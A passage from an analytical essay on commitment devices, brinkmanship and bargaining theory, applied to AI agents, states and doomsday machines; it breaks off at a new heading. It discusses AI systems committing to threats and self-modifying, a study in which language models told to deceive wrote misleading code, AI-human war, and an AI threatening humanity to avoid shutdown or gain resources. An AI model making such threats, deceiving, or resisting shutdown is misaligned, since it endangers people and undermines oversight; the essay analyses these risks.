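| 10% | 28% | 35.2% | 2.0 |

In this example, refusals are still the main problem when the error rate is low. When a threat is so severe that almost nobody refuses it, errors account for most of the remaining risk. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of crises. A device that fires wrongly in one crisis out of a hundred has about a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a hundred crises. The error rate, e, has to be estimated from the accident record of real warning systems.

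### Brinkmanship

Chicken also shows how much risk a side should accept in brinkmanship. Suppose a driver expects pressing on to cause a crash with probability r, giving him -10, and otherwise to win, giving him 1. Swerving gives him -1, so he should press on as long as r is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If a crash gave him -1,000 instead, the limit would drop to about 0.2 per cent.

If the two sides knew each other's limits, the one with the lower limit would have no reason to start a crisis. They run real risks because they are unsure who is more resolute. In a 1988 article, Robert Powell modeled a brinkmanship crisis as a sequence of bargaining moves between two states, each uncertain of the other's resolve.

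Military strength played almost no part in the standard models. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) added it by assuming that a state that uses more force is more likely to win the conventional fight but also raises the risk of nuclear escalation. One of its main results is that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side, so the model tends to predict restraint.

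*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) models a crisis in which a defender chooses how strong to make its conventional forces, a challenger decides whether to challenge, and the defender then gives way or fights. Neither side ever launches nuclear weapons on purpose, but while they fight, the war can turn nuclear by accident at a constant rate. Schram lists automated launch decisions among the things that raise this rate, along with larger arsenals and decentralized control. In the model, evenly matched sides fight longer, so their wars are the most likely to turn nuclear.

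Deterrence needs two conditions. The defender's chance p of winning the conventional war must be high enough that it would really fight, and also high enough to put the challenger off. In symbols, p must be at least

- 1 - αv/(c + nN) for the defender to fight,
- αv/(c + nN) for the challenger to stay away.

Each side uses its own values here. In these expressions, v is the value of the prize, c is the cost of fighting per unit of time, N is the loss from a nuclear exchange, and α measures how quickly conventional wars end. Raising n makes war worse for both sides, so it increases the first threshold and lowers the second. Its effect on deterrence depends on which threshold is higher.

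In an example with invented numbers, α and c are 1 and N is 100 for both sides, and n doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. If the prize is worth only 0.8 to each side, the defender's willingness to fight is the problem, and the p it needs to fight rises from 0.60 to 0.73. If the prize is worth 1.5 to each, the challenger's willingness is the problem, and the p needed to deter it falls from 0.75 to 0.50. In both cases, the chance of a nuclear exchange in an evenly matched war doubles from about 0.25 to 0.5 per cent.

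So riskier automation could strengthen deterrence over something that both sides value highly and weaken it over something that neither values much. It also gives a state that fights a reason to finish quickly. Schram suggests that this helps explain the Soviet Union's overwhelming use of force in Hungary in 1956, which fits poorly with models that predict restraint. But n in this model is a background hazard that both sides know, whereas a government that built a risky machine to extract concessions would be choosing n, and its rival might misjudge the level it chose.

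### The commitment race

In a commitment race, those who bind themselves earliest do so when they know least. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this problem for AI systems that are at least as capable as people and choose actions purely by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats, however unfairly they arose, unless it cares enough about its reputation. Once one such agent has committed itself, it can largely control the behaviour of another that hasn't.

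In this account, being first depends less on timing than on what each agent knows when it commits. An agent that learns of its rival's commitment before making its own will adapt to it, so it may prefer to commit before finding out. Thinking for longer has the same drawback if the rival can predict or inspect the agent's reasoning. As a group, the agents would gain by learning more before any of them commits, but each one gains by committing sooner. An agent may even rewrite itself to follow, from then on, whatever policy looked best before it knew anything about its rivals, which amounts to making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo once resolved to follow such a policy himself and was later glad that he could not bind himself to it.

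In his main example, two AI systems modify themselves before they meet so that they will resist bullying. Each will severely punish anyone who makes an unreasonable demand, but they define "unreasonable" slightly differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

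These rules can conflict even when both are defensible. For example, two agents divide 100 units, and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, so each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. Meaning only to defend themselves, the first agent has bound itself to punish anyone who offers it less than 67, and the second to punish anyone who offers it less than 50. They would need 117 units to satisfy both demands, so any division of the 100 units triggers at least one punishment.

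One objection is that capable agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that the pressure to commit early stops them from thinking it through. This is plausible but hard to assess without knowing how large the advantage of being first is. In the Chicken model, an agent that expects others to race too has a strong reason to hold back, and this reason grows stronger as the crash gets worse. The race is most dangerous among agents that don't consider this until after they have bound themselves. Another objection is that an agent so easily rushed would fall for other bad arguments to "act now before it's too late" and so be too incompetent to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it.

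Reputation may also weaken the incentive. A child who hands over lunch money once can expect to be robbed again, so refusing is often sensible even when it hurts. Bullies who expect refusals have less to gain. Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare in most human societies. Kokotajlo thinks reputation might have less effect among powerful AI systems, partly because a single threat could be devastating enough to outweigh concerns about reputation. He adds that repeated dealings don't always favour the victim, since in game theory a long relationship can have many stable patterns, including lopsided ones.

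The prospect of retaliation can deter a threat by raising K, the threatener's loss from carrying it out. In the private-information example, if the threatener would lose 3 by carrying out its threat and expects the target to inflict another 2 in return, it no longer profits from making the threat. But the target has to make its retaliation believable, just as the threatener must with its threat, and some AI systems might be hard to retaliate against.

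The most direct defence is a known policy of ignoring threats. If every target refused whatever the consequences, a threatener could only lose. But until enough targets adopt this policy, it increases the share of threats that are carried out. Suppose K is 1 and a fraction f of targets never yield, while the rest still refuse 20 per cent of the time. If the threatener can't tell which kind it faces, threats stay profitable until f reaches 37.5 per cent, and above that level they stop. Just below it, the machine carries out almost half of all threats instead of a fifth.

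A policy of refusal is also a commitment, so the threatener has to know about it before binding itself. The policy also needs a rule for telling a threat from a hard bargain, and two agents with different rules could end up like the pair who disagreed about bullying. Commitments that take effect only if the other side rejects a particular compromise might avoid some of these clashes.

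## How binding promises can prevent war

Two governments can know everything about each other's strength, agree on a fair peace, and still fight because one of them will later be strong enough to break the settlement. A binding promise would solve this commitment problem.

### A promise that loses its force

Suppose two states divide one unit of income in each of ten periods. Either can start a war in any period. From then on, the winner takes all the income, but the war costs each side 0.1 per period. In the first period, each state has an even chance of winning. From the second period on, one of them, the rising state, would win with probability 0.8.

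If the declining state fights today, it expects 0.5 minus 0.1 in each period, or 4.0 over all ten periods. If it waits, the rising state can get 0.7 per period by fighting tomorrow and will accept no less. That leaves the declining state at most 0.3 in each of the last nine periods. Even if the rising state hands over the whole unit today, the declining state gets no more than 3.7 in total, so it fights today.

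War leaves both states worse off, because each gets only 4.0 and together they get 8 of the 10 units. The rising state would willingly promise the declining state 0.45 in every period, which would total 4.5 for the declining state and 5.5 for the rising state. But from the next period on, the declining state would accept as little as 0.1 per period to avoid a war, so the rising state could demand 0.9. Breaking the promise could therefore gain the rising state 0.35 per period, or 3.15 over nine periods. A commitment device has to impose a penalty of at least that much for breaking the promise.

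Better terms can reduce the incentive to cheat that the device must overcome. If the declining state takes the whole unit today, it needs only a third of each later unit to reach 4.0, and the most the rising state could gain by breaking its word falls to 2.1.

Fearon described this mechanism in his 1995 article, and Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite Powell's article as the standard example of bargaining that fails even though both sides have complete information. The philosopher Simon Goldstein gives historical cases in his paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. Some scholars argue that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger. This explanation differs from the one discussed earlier, misjudgements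 about British and Russian resolve, but both could be partly right.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes up by 0.1 per period and reaches 0.8 in the fourth. The declining state could then take everything for three periods and 0.3 in each of the other seven, for a total of 5.1. Neither state would do better by fighting at any point, so they don't need a binding promise. Goldstein cites a 1996 paper in which Fearon argues generally that rational states may be able to bargain their way through gradual shifts.

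### Promising not to crush a rival

Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to a United States that is about to build AI far ahead of anyone else's. The fear is that this would give the country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way against all others indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believed in it might attack first. The existential threat here is to the rival state's survival, not humanity's. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to use its advantage to threaten a rival's survival.

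In the paper's model, the American government is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival doesn't know which. As an invented example, suppose that each side would lose 10 in a preventive war and that an aggressive government would gain 50 by dominating its rival. Giving up 5 as a gesture of goodwill wouldn't show that the government is restrained, because an aggressive one would also give up 5 to avoid a war and then gain 50. A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word can work, but it has to be at least 50.

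Penalties that large are hard to find and even harder to maintain. A sum that seems ruinous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made enormously richer. Reputation wouldn't restrain a dominant state either, because it would have few later dealings to protect. Leaders also change, so even a sincere promise is weak evidence of what a later leader would do once the country gained the advantage.

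Patell and Guest suggest some commitment devices, which they call speculative. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, with the agreement that the host would destroy them if America attacked its rival. To avoid losing the chips, America would have to seize them at the same moment as it struck. Alternatively, a switch could cut the power to important military data centres whenever sensors detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest find a loose precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

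Another proposal is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attack. The rival would need to check that such weapons make up most of the arsenal, and that the owner can't unlock them by faking an attack. A device that disables a missile when it enters foreign airspace would be simpler, because it only needs to track the missile's location.

These devices resemble a doomsday machine that punishes its owner, and they share some of its faults. A false alarm could cripple the country's defences, so an enemy would have good reason to cause one.

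A government could also train its AI systems to refuse to help with conquest. But developers can't yet make refusals reliable, and anyone with access to the weights can remove them with a little more training. To trust the commitment, a rival would also have to rule out secret systems that lack this training, and successors that the first system helped to build without it.

The weakest premise is that any penalty for breaking the promise would still work after the balance of power had changed. Patell and Guest accept that credible restraint is very difficult if the rival is sure that America will gain the advantage and wants to use it. They are more hopeful if the rival has doubts. Suppose the rival rates the harm from losing its independence at 100 and the harm from a preventive war at 10. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of losing its independence is above 10 per cent. If it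 sees an even chance that the advantage is possible, an even chance that America gets it first and a 60 per cent chance that America would then use it, the combined chance is 15 per cent, and it attacks. If reassurance halved the 60 per cent, the combined chance would fall to 7.5 per cent, and the rival would wait.

An imperfect promise can be enough to prevent war, but nobody knows the real figures, and the threshold falls as the feared loss grows relative to the cost of war. Some reassurances could backfire. New rules for secret AI weapons, for instance, might convince a rival that such weapons were coming. A country that becomes good at binding itself also gives others a reason to demand more promises.

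### Bargains between people and AI systems

Goldstein uses the same theory to argue that humans and AI systems would be unusually likely to fight each other if the AI systems had goals that conflict with ours, could reason strategically and were about as powerful as people. They wouldn't need a government to fight, since enough of them acting together inside existing countries could fight a civil war.

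People and AI systems would both be better off compromising than fighting a war. But AI systems will probably keep getting stronger as developers use more data and computing power, new abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems help design better ones. People who expect to be weaker later can't rely on any bargain they make now, so they are tempted to attack early. AI systems that foresee this are tempted to attack even earlier.

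Some compromises would shift power. AI systems that accept an off-switch become weaker in every later dispute, and people become weaker if they let AI systems improve themselves. States face the same problem with high ground such as the Golan Heights, because whoever gets it is better placed to take more. Goldstein's main remedy is to slow the growth of AI capabilities. This fits the ten-period example, where peace was possible without any promise because power shifted gradually.

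Goldstein also sees a commitment problem in keeping a war limited. In his example, both sides get 0.4 if they fight a limited war and 0.1 if they fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. A binding promise by either side to hold back would keep the war limited, because the other would then get 0.4 by holding back too and only 0.3 by not doing so.

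The content of such a promise is less clear. States at war can spare each other's cities and civilians, but AI systems may have neither. Goldstein borrows an idea that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955, a public list of the retaliation that each act of war would bring. An AI version might match each human city with a particular cluster of computers.

The weakest premise is that AI systems would stay roughly as strong as people for long enough to bargain with them. Goldstein sets aside systems that are much weaker or much stronger, but the rapid growth that creates his commitment problem would also shorten the period when the two sides are roughly equal. He also bases his prediction of sudden shifts in power partly on jumps in benchmark scores, even though he argues that such scores are a poor guide to who would win a war.

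### Programs that read each other

In the ten-period example, only the rising state is tempted to break the deal, so one binding promise is enough. Often both sides are tempted. Suppose that two states must each decide whether to disarm or arm, with these payoffs, the row state's first:

| | Other state disarms | Other state arms |
|---|---|---|
| Disarm | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| Arm | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each state does better by arming whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual disarmament to mutual arming. If one state binds itself to disarm, the other arms and gets a payoff of 3. The promise therefore has to be conditional, and each state needs to know that the other's condition will be met.

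The economist R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 described a solution, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named program equilibrium in 2004. Each state submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing a move. The simplest such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both states submit it, both disarm and get 2. A state that submits anything else faces an armed opponent and gets at most 0.

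This works only if the two programs match exactly, so even a renamed variable would make both states arm. Andrew Critch and others have studied a program that cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Nobody can exploit the program, because it never cooperates without this proof. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two copies will each find a proof and cooperate, rather than wait for each other forever, if they can search for long enough proofs.

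A more trusting program does worse. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in its rule gives the suspicious program, which defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that the two programs make opposite moves when they meet. Since no program can exploit the suspicious one, it defects and the trusting one cooperates.

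Programs that read each other can also prevent a crash in Chicken. Suppose each driver hands the steering to a program that swerves if the other car is running an identical program and goes straight if it isn't. Both cars swerve, and each driver gets 0. A driver who installs anything else faces a car going straight and gets -1 at best, so throwing out the steering wheel no longer gives an advantage. But if the drivers install slightly different versions, both cars go straight and each driver loses 10. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same mistake only brings back the ordinary bad outcome, mutual defection. When the punishment for a mismatch is war, a conditional promise is also a threat, and incompatible promises can cause a war just as incompatible demands can.

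### Almost any bargain can hold

Ehud Kalai and co-authors generalized this idea in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). As *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains, each player can make a commitment that depends on the others' commitments, or decline to commit and play the ordinary game. A folk theorem shows that nearly any outcome can be stable, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself. In the territory example, where war is worth 40 to each side, conditional commitments could support any division that gives each side between 40 and 60.

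This removes the commitment problem when both sides know the facts. In the ten-period example, the two states could submit programs that share the income for all ten periods and punish any departure. But the model assumes that nobody can replace a program after power has shifted, and the rising state had no way to bind itself like this. The theorem therefore shows what binding programs would achieve, but not how to create them.

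The programs also have to be readable. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can secretly swap its program for one that looks the same to the other side but behaves differently, the only stable outcomes without randomization are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means everyone defects. Testing a program without reading it has the same weakness, because its owner can change how it behaves in any situation the tests leave out.

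Programs may be able to read each other only partially, though. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which eight kinds of program met at random and the more successful ones spread. When programs could read each other fully, every simulated population ended in complete cooperation, although universal defection was also stable. When programs could read each other less clearly, cooperation generally declined. These populations had a long time to adjust, however, while two states in a crisis may meet only once.

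### Showing strength without giving it away

Binding promises don't help if one side is hiding how strong it is. Suppose two states are disputing a territory worth 100, and each is equally likely to be weak or strong. Equal opponents have even chances, a strong state beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time, and war costs each side 10. A strong state that doesn't know its opponent's strength has a 65 per cent chance of winning, so it values war at 55. If both are strong, each wants at least 55, but there is only 100 to divide. Fearon argued that asking the other side how strong it is wouldn't help, because a weak state has an incentive to claim to be strong.

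Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay proved a general version of this in 2011. According to Clifton's agenda, they showed that a settlement certain to keep the peace exists only if war is costly enough, because the settlement has to satisfy each side even if that side is as strong as it could be. In this example, war would have to cost each side at least 15.

If both states could prove their strength, they would always find a bargain that both preferred to war. But proof can help an enemy, as it did with the doomsday machine. For example, if a state reveals where its missiles are, its enemy can target them.

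DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, add a device that reveals private information only if the other side's commitments meet a condition. A state could release that information only to a program bound to use it to set peace terms. They prove a folk theorem and give conditions under which private information causes the players no loss. Under those conditions, the commitment and disclosure devices together remove the two main causes of war between rational states, private information and the commitment problem.

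*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes how programs could hold each other to an agreed plan. Each program has a small chance of stopping at once and playing its part of the plan. Otherwise it simulates the other program, then keeps to the plan if the other did and punishes it if not. The random stopping prevents an endless chain of programs simulating each other. With a 5 per cent chance of stopping, a chain would run through 20 programs on average.

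Even a state that makes threats could gain from its opponents' disclosure. In an earlier example, a state demanded 65 from opponents whose costs of war it couldn't see, and 37.5 per cent of them chose to fight. If those opponents could prove their costs, the state could demand slightly less from each than the amount that would make it fight. There would be no wars, and the state's average result would rise from about 56 to about 62.

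But disclosure only reveals what somebody knows. Goldstein notes that there has never been a war between humans and AI, and that AI capabilities are hard to measure even for the people who build the systems. Two sides could share all their information and still disagree about who would win. Fey and Ramsay's result assumes that both would calculate the same odds from the same facts, and as Clifton's agenda points out, agreeing on that calculation could become a bargaining problem too.

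### Language models with visible code

Until recently, this was almost entirely theory. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can read and write programs of this kind. The researchers first showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate throughout ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with comments and revealing class names removed, and 84 per cent with every name in the code scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

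An error rate of 12 per cent would matter in a crisis. Suppose the drivers in Chicken use programs that swerve for a cooperative opponent, and each program mistakes the other for a cheat 12 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they crash in 1.4 per cent of games, slightly more than the 1 per cent for drivers who choose at random in ordinary Chicken. Models have improved since this test, so they probably make fewer errors now. But someone may write a program specifically to mislead its reader, which the people who wrote those 239 strategies had no reason to do.

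In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs that played against each other. After each match, each copy could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some copies to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies wrote misleading code but gained little from it. The cooperative copies lost a modest amount to the others and spent much of their effort on defences.

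The researchers then used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread, and the long-term results depended on the game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an entirely cooperative population and an entirely deceptive one were both stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense, the plain score-maximizers took over.

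Visible code may explain only part of the cooperation. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match, and after that the models relied more on what had happened in earlier matches. Repeated play can support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma even when players can't read each other's code. So although the experiment shows that language models can handle visible code, it is weak evidence that they would keep the peace in a single encounter where a mistake could be fatal.

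### Rival bargains and unequal promises

Folk theorems show that many bargains can be stable, but not which one the two sides will reach. Two programs built on different ideas of fairness can still end up fighting, like the AI systems in Kokotajlo's example. Each side also gains by fixing its preferred terms first, which brings back the commitment race.

Clifton's agenda examines commitments that take effect only if the other side rejects a particular compromise. If both sides calculate the compromise in the same way, and it gives each more than it could expect from the original contest of threats, neither has a reason to make a threat that doesn't allow for the compromise. But the Effective Altruism Foundation version calls this mechanism "brittle", because it fails if the two sides use different rules for a fair split or estimate the payoffs slightly differently. It proposes that they commit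 to a bargaining procedure instead, such as taking turns to make offers. They would still have to agree on the procedure, but they could do that before they knew which terms it would produce. Another response is to use safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain without leaving any of them worse off.

Real AI systems are also much harder to read than the short programs in these models. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* warns that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their strategies or source code, and that different agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

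Finally, the side that needs to make a promise may be unable to bind itself. In the ten-period example, a commitment device does the most good when the rising state has it. If only the declining state has one, it can do little except make a threat, such as to sabotage its rival's AI programme if that programme passes some limit. And in Chicken, if only one driver can bind himself, he doesn't need a conditional promise, because he can win by throwing out his steering wheel.

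The imbalance between people and AI systems could be severe. People can copy an AI system and test it thousands of times, even if they can't fully understand it, but an AI system can't do the same to a government. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they have more to gain from peaceful trade. Those rights would also let AI systems hold people to their promises, but only as long as human courts were willing to enforce the rights.

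## Threats to destroy a society or humanity

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, described a doomsday machine as a thought experiment in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a chapter that Air Force Magazine excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). The machine sits thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If the computer detects, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States, the machine kills everyone on Earth, Americans included. Kahn estimated that it would cost $10 billion and thought that, coding errors aside, it looked like the ideal way to deter a direct attack.

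A second version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, would also deter lesser acts. The United States would publish a criminal code listing everything the Soviet Union must not do, and a computer would monitor world affairs closely for violations. Any violation would trigger the machine and end the world. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own machine and publish its own code. The two codes would almost certainly clash, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine. This would be a commitment race that ends in incompatible commitments. AI brings the computer that judges violations closer to feasibility than any other part of the design.

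*Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) lists six qualities Kahn wanted in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine does well on the first four but fails on control. Kahn objected that if deterrence broke down for any reason, the machine would kill too many people too automatically, and nobody could intervene. He didn't think giving leaders control of the trigger would solve the problem, because he doubted that the Western powers would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world.

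He had once worried that some colonel would hear of the idea and write an official requirement for it, but he found that everyone rejected it. He thought most decision-makers would rather run a large risk of surprise attack than adopt it. His main explanation, apart from morality and politics, was that both superpowers had too much to lose. But he expected less cautious countries to become rich and technically capable. In a passage that Wohlstetter quotes, he warned that one of them might be desperate or ambitious enough "to gamble all".

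### When a total threat pays

Suppose a threatener gains 1 if the target complies and loses 100 if it carries out the threat. If refusal always leads to destruction and the target refuses with probability r, the threatener expects to gain 1 - r and lose 100r. The threat has a positive expected value for the threatener only if r is below 1/101, or just under 1 per cent.

The threatener can loosen this condition by making destruction possible instead of certain. If a refusal leads to destruction with probability e, the threatener expects to gain from the threat when r is below 1/(1 + 100e).

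| Chance that a refusal leads to destruction | Threat pays if the chance of refusal is below | Chance of destruction at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.91% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.50% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 0.09% |

Even a small risk can frighten a target into giving in. In the earlier example, where the target gives in once the chance of punishment is above 0.1 per cent, a 1 per cent risk would win the same concession as certain punishment. Kahn similarly wrote that "a small risk of utter destruction" may deter nations better than certain but lesser damage.

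The last column of the table never reaches 1 per cent. The threatener can't gain more than the prize, so a threat is worth making only if its chance of ending in destruction is smaller than the value of the prize divided by the loss from destruction. Accidents count towards this limit, so in this example a machine with more than a 1 per cent chance of going off by mistake isn't worth building even if every target complies. If a country values its survival at a million times the prize, the limit is one in a million, and it is hard to see how anyone could test a doomsday machine well enough to be sure the risk was below that.

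This limit depends on how likely the threatener believes the target is to refuse. If it thinks that one target in 200 would refuse when the true figure is one in five, it will make a threat that leads to destruction 20 per cent of the time. The limit also applies to each threat separately, while the risks add up over many threats. Most of the potential victims have no say in any of them.

Desperation can make the threat worthwhile. Suppose a government expects an invader to overthrow it, and counts this as a loss of 99. It still counts destruction as a loss of 100, but the threat is now worthwhile unless the probability that the target will refuse is more than 100/101. If a threatener doesn't care about survival and would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, any chance of compliance makes the threat worthwhile.

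### One state or everyone

A target that cares only about itself loses everything whether the threatener destroys its society or all of humanity. The threatener might survive the destruction of the target's society but would normally die if humanity were destroyed, so it should prefer the narrower threat if it can choose. It might threaten everyone if its weapon can't be confined to the target's society, if it wants to deter the whole world at once, or if the target cares about people elsewhere.

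Threatening humanity also makes enemies of bystanders. Kahn guessed that perhaps two-thirds of the world's people felt they had no part in the Cold War but lived in the world it endangered. He saw a related problem with allies, who would find a threat of general war too dangerous to live with if it was credible and useless as protection if it wasn't.

### Have nuclear threats worked?

Nobody has built a doomsday machine, so the nearest evidence comes from states whose nuclear weapons could destroy another state. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) studied 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and others 32 per cent. After controlling for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, they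 found no statistically significant difference. The nuclear states' failures include Britain's 1982 demand that Argentina leave the Falkland Islands and American threats over the hostages in Tehran.

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are good for punishing an opponent but bad for seizing things, and might ruin the territory in dispute. Using them would also provoke a worldwide backlash, which a coercer rarely has enough at stake to accept. In theory, brinkmanship could make nuclear threats credible, but leaders dislike giving up control. Nuclear-armed challengers made a show of force in 78 per cent of cases, only slightly more often than other challengers (74 per cent).

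The political scientist Matthew Kroenig disagrees, arguing that a state with the larger arsenal expects to lose less in a nuclear war and so can run greater risks in a crisis. Across 52 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents, he found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win a crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that winning a crisis is different from making a successful threat. The data Kroenig used count the 1964 hostage crisis in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the United States never threatened the Soviet Union during it.

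Kroenig (2013), replying to an earlier version of Sechser and Fuhrmann's work, complained that almost nothing in their data predicts success, and that some of their results imply that weakness helps. He added that theorists have known since 1960 that nuclear threats are hard to believe, and have developed the theory of brinkmanship to explain how states overcome this.

Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger reanalysed the same threats in *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014). By their count, nuclear-armed states attempted compellence about once in 1,000 opportunities and other states about once in 16,000. Nuclear-armed states also succeeded far more often per opportunity. But once a state had made a threat, its chance of success was much the same with or without nuclear weapons. Since 1945, 10 out of 49 threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded, compared with 16 out of 69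 by other states.

Great powers may make more threats because they have more disputes and stronger armies, not because they have nuclear weapons. Kroenig and his colleagues answer that the same countries behave differently depending on whose nuclear arsenal is larger, and that no nuclear-armed state in the data tried to compel one with more nuclear weapons. If they are right, the worry is that AI commitment devices could also encourage threats. A device that did so without making each threat more likely to succeed would lead to more refusals, and some of those refusals would trigger the device.

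Most of the threats in this dispute were not nuclear, although the challenger had nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, found only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945 and judged about 30 per cent of them successful. The plausible successes were against Japan in 1945, in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and against China in 1969. Even these didn't need a commitment device. Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes Michael Gerson's conclusion, from a study of the 1969 conflict, that no available evidence shows Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike on China. Moscow was apparently trying to frighten Beijing into negotiating.

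Downes and Glaser attribute the mixed record to selection. A target that expects a nuclear threat can concede early, so those that stay in the crisis tend to be about as committed as the challenger, and relative strength no longer predicts who will win. A target that didn't expect the threat hasn't had the chance to concede early to avoid it, and is more likely to give in to a much stronger opponent. The published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), keeps this distinction. The distinction suggests that a newly revealed AI-controlled weapon might win concessions the first time, but fewer once governments learned to expect such threats.

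Russia's threats during the war in Ukraine had some effect. *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) concludes that they shaped how Western governments saw the risks, but that Western restraint and careful management of escalation limited their coercive power. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (Desyatnikov, 2026) argues that the threats held back American military aid under President Biden but had lost their force by late 2025. Many of the threats were meant to keep other countries out of a war of conquest, so they are deterrent threats, which data on compellence exclude.

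If seven in ten targets refuse, as Downes and Glaser's figures suggest, a threatener facing the losses in the earlier example would find threats worthwhile only if it carried out no more than about one in 230 of those refused. Making destruction certain should persuade more targets to comply, but refusals would have to fall from 70 per cent to below 1 per cent for the threats to be worthwhile. Ten cases are too few to show whether any machine could achieve that.

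### Four possible threateners

The motives and means behind a total threat vary widely, as does what AI would contribute.

| Threatener | Motive | Means | Credibility | What AI would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear state defending itself | Survival | Has them already | High | Retaliation after its leaders are dead |
| Nuclear state seeking conquest | Territory, influence | Has them already | Low | A way to bind leaders who wouldn't want to launch |
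| Non-state extortionist | Money, political demands | Probably lacks them | Low | Mainly help in getting a weapon |
| AI system with its own aims | Resources, avoiding shutdown | Would need control of weapons or vital infrastructure | Depends on whether it needs people | Speed, copies, self-modification |

A state's threat to defend itself is credible without a machine, so automation helps mainly if the state fears losing its leaders before they can respond, which is the danger Perimeter addressed. Automation also increases the risk of accidents.

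A machine would add more to a threat made for conquest. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, point out that computers don't take into account whether using nuclear weapons is irrational or ruinous unless someone programs them to. But a province is worth little compared with the damage of a nuclear war, so the aggressor can accept only a tiny risk of having to carry out the threat. It might do better to seize the land by conventional means and then threaten anyone who tries to take it back. *Territorial aspect of nuclear deterrence since the war in Ukraine* classes Russia as a country that has already used nuclear leverage to expand its territory.

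An extortionist who wants money can't easily convince others that he would end humanity, because he couldn't spend the money afterward. A group that wants the world to end is more believable but has little reason to bargain. The worst case is probably a group whose members would die for a limited demand, especially if it has no territory to retaliate against. It would still have to get a weapon and prove that it has one without revealing its location. Time magazine reported the physicist W. H. Clark's claim that both superpowers could already build near-doomsday bombs, and that such bombs were disturbingly cheap and simple to make.

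An AI system that could run without people might lose little by destroying them, so its threat to destroy humanity needn't be suicidal. But a system that still depends on people to run power stations and make chips has as much to lose as a state does. To have a reason to make the threat, a system would also have to be strong enough to destroy humanity but too weak to take what it wanted without bargaining. Nobody knows whether AI systems will ever be in that position, or for how long.

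### Threats against what altruists value

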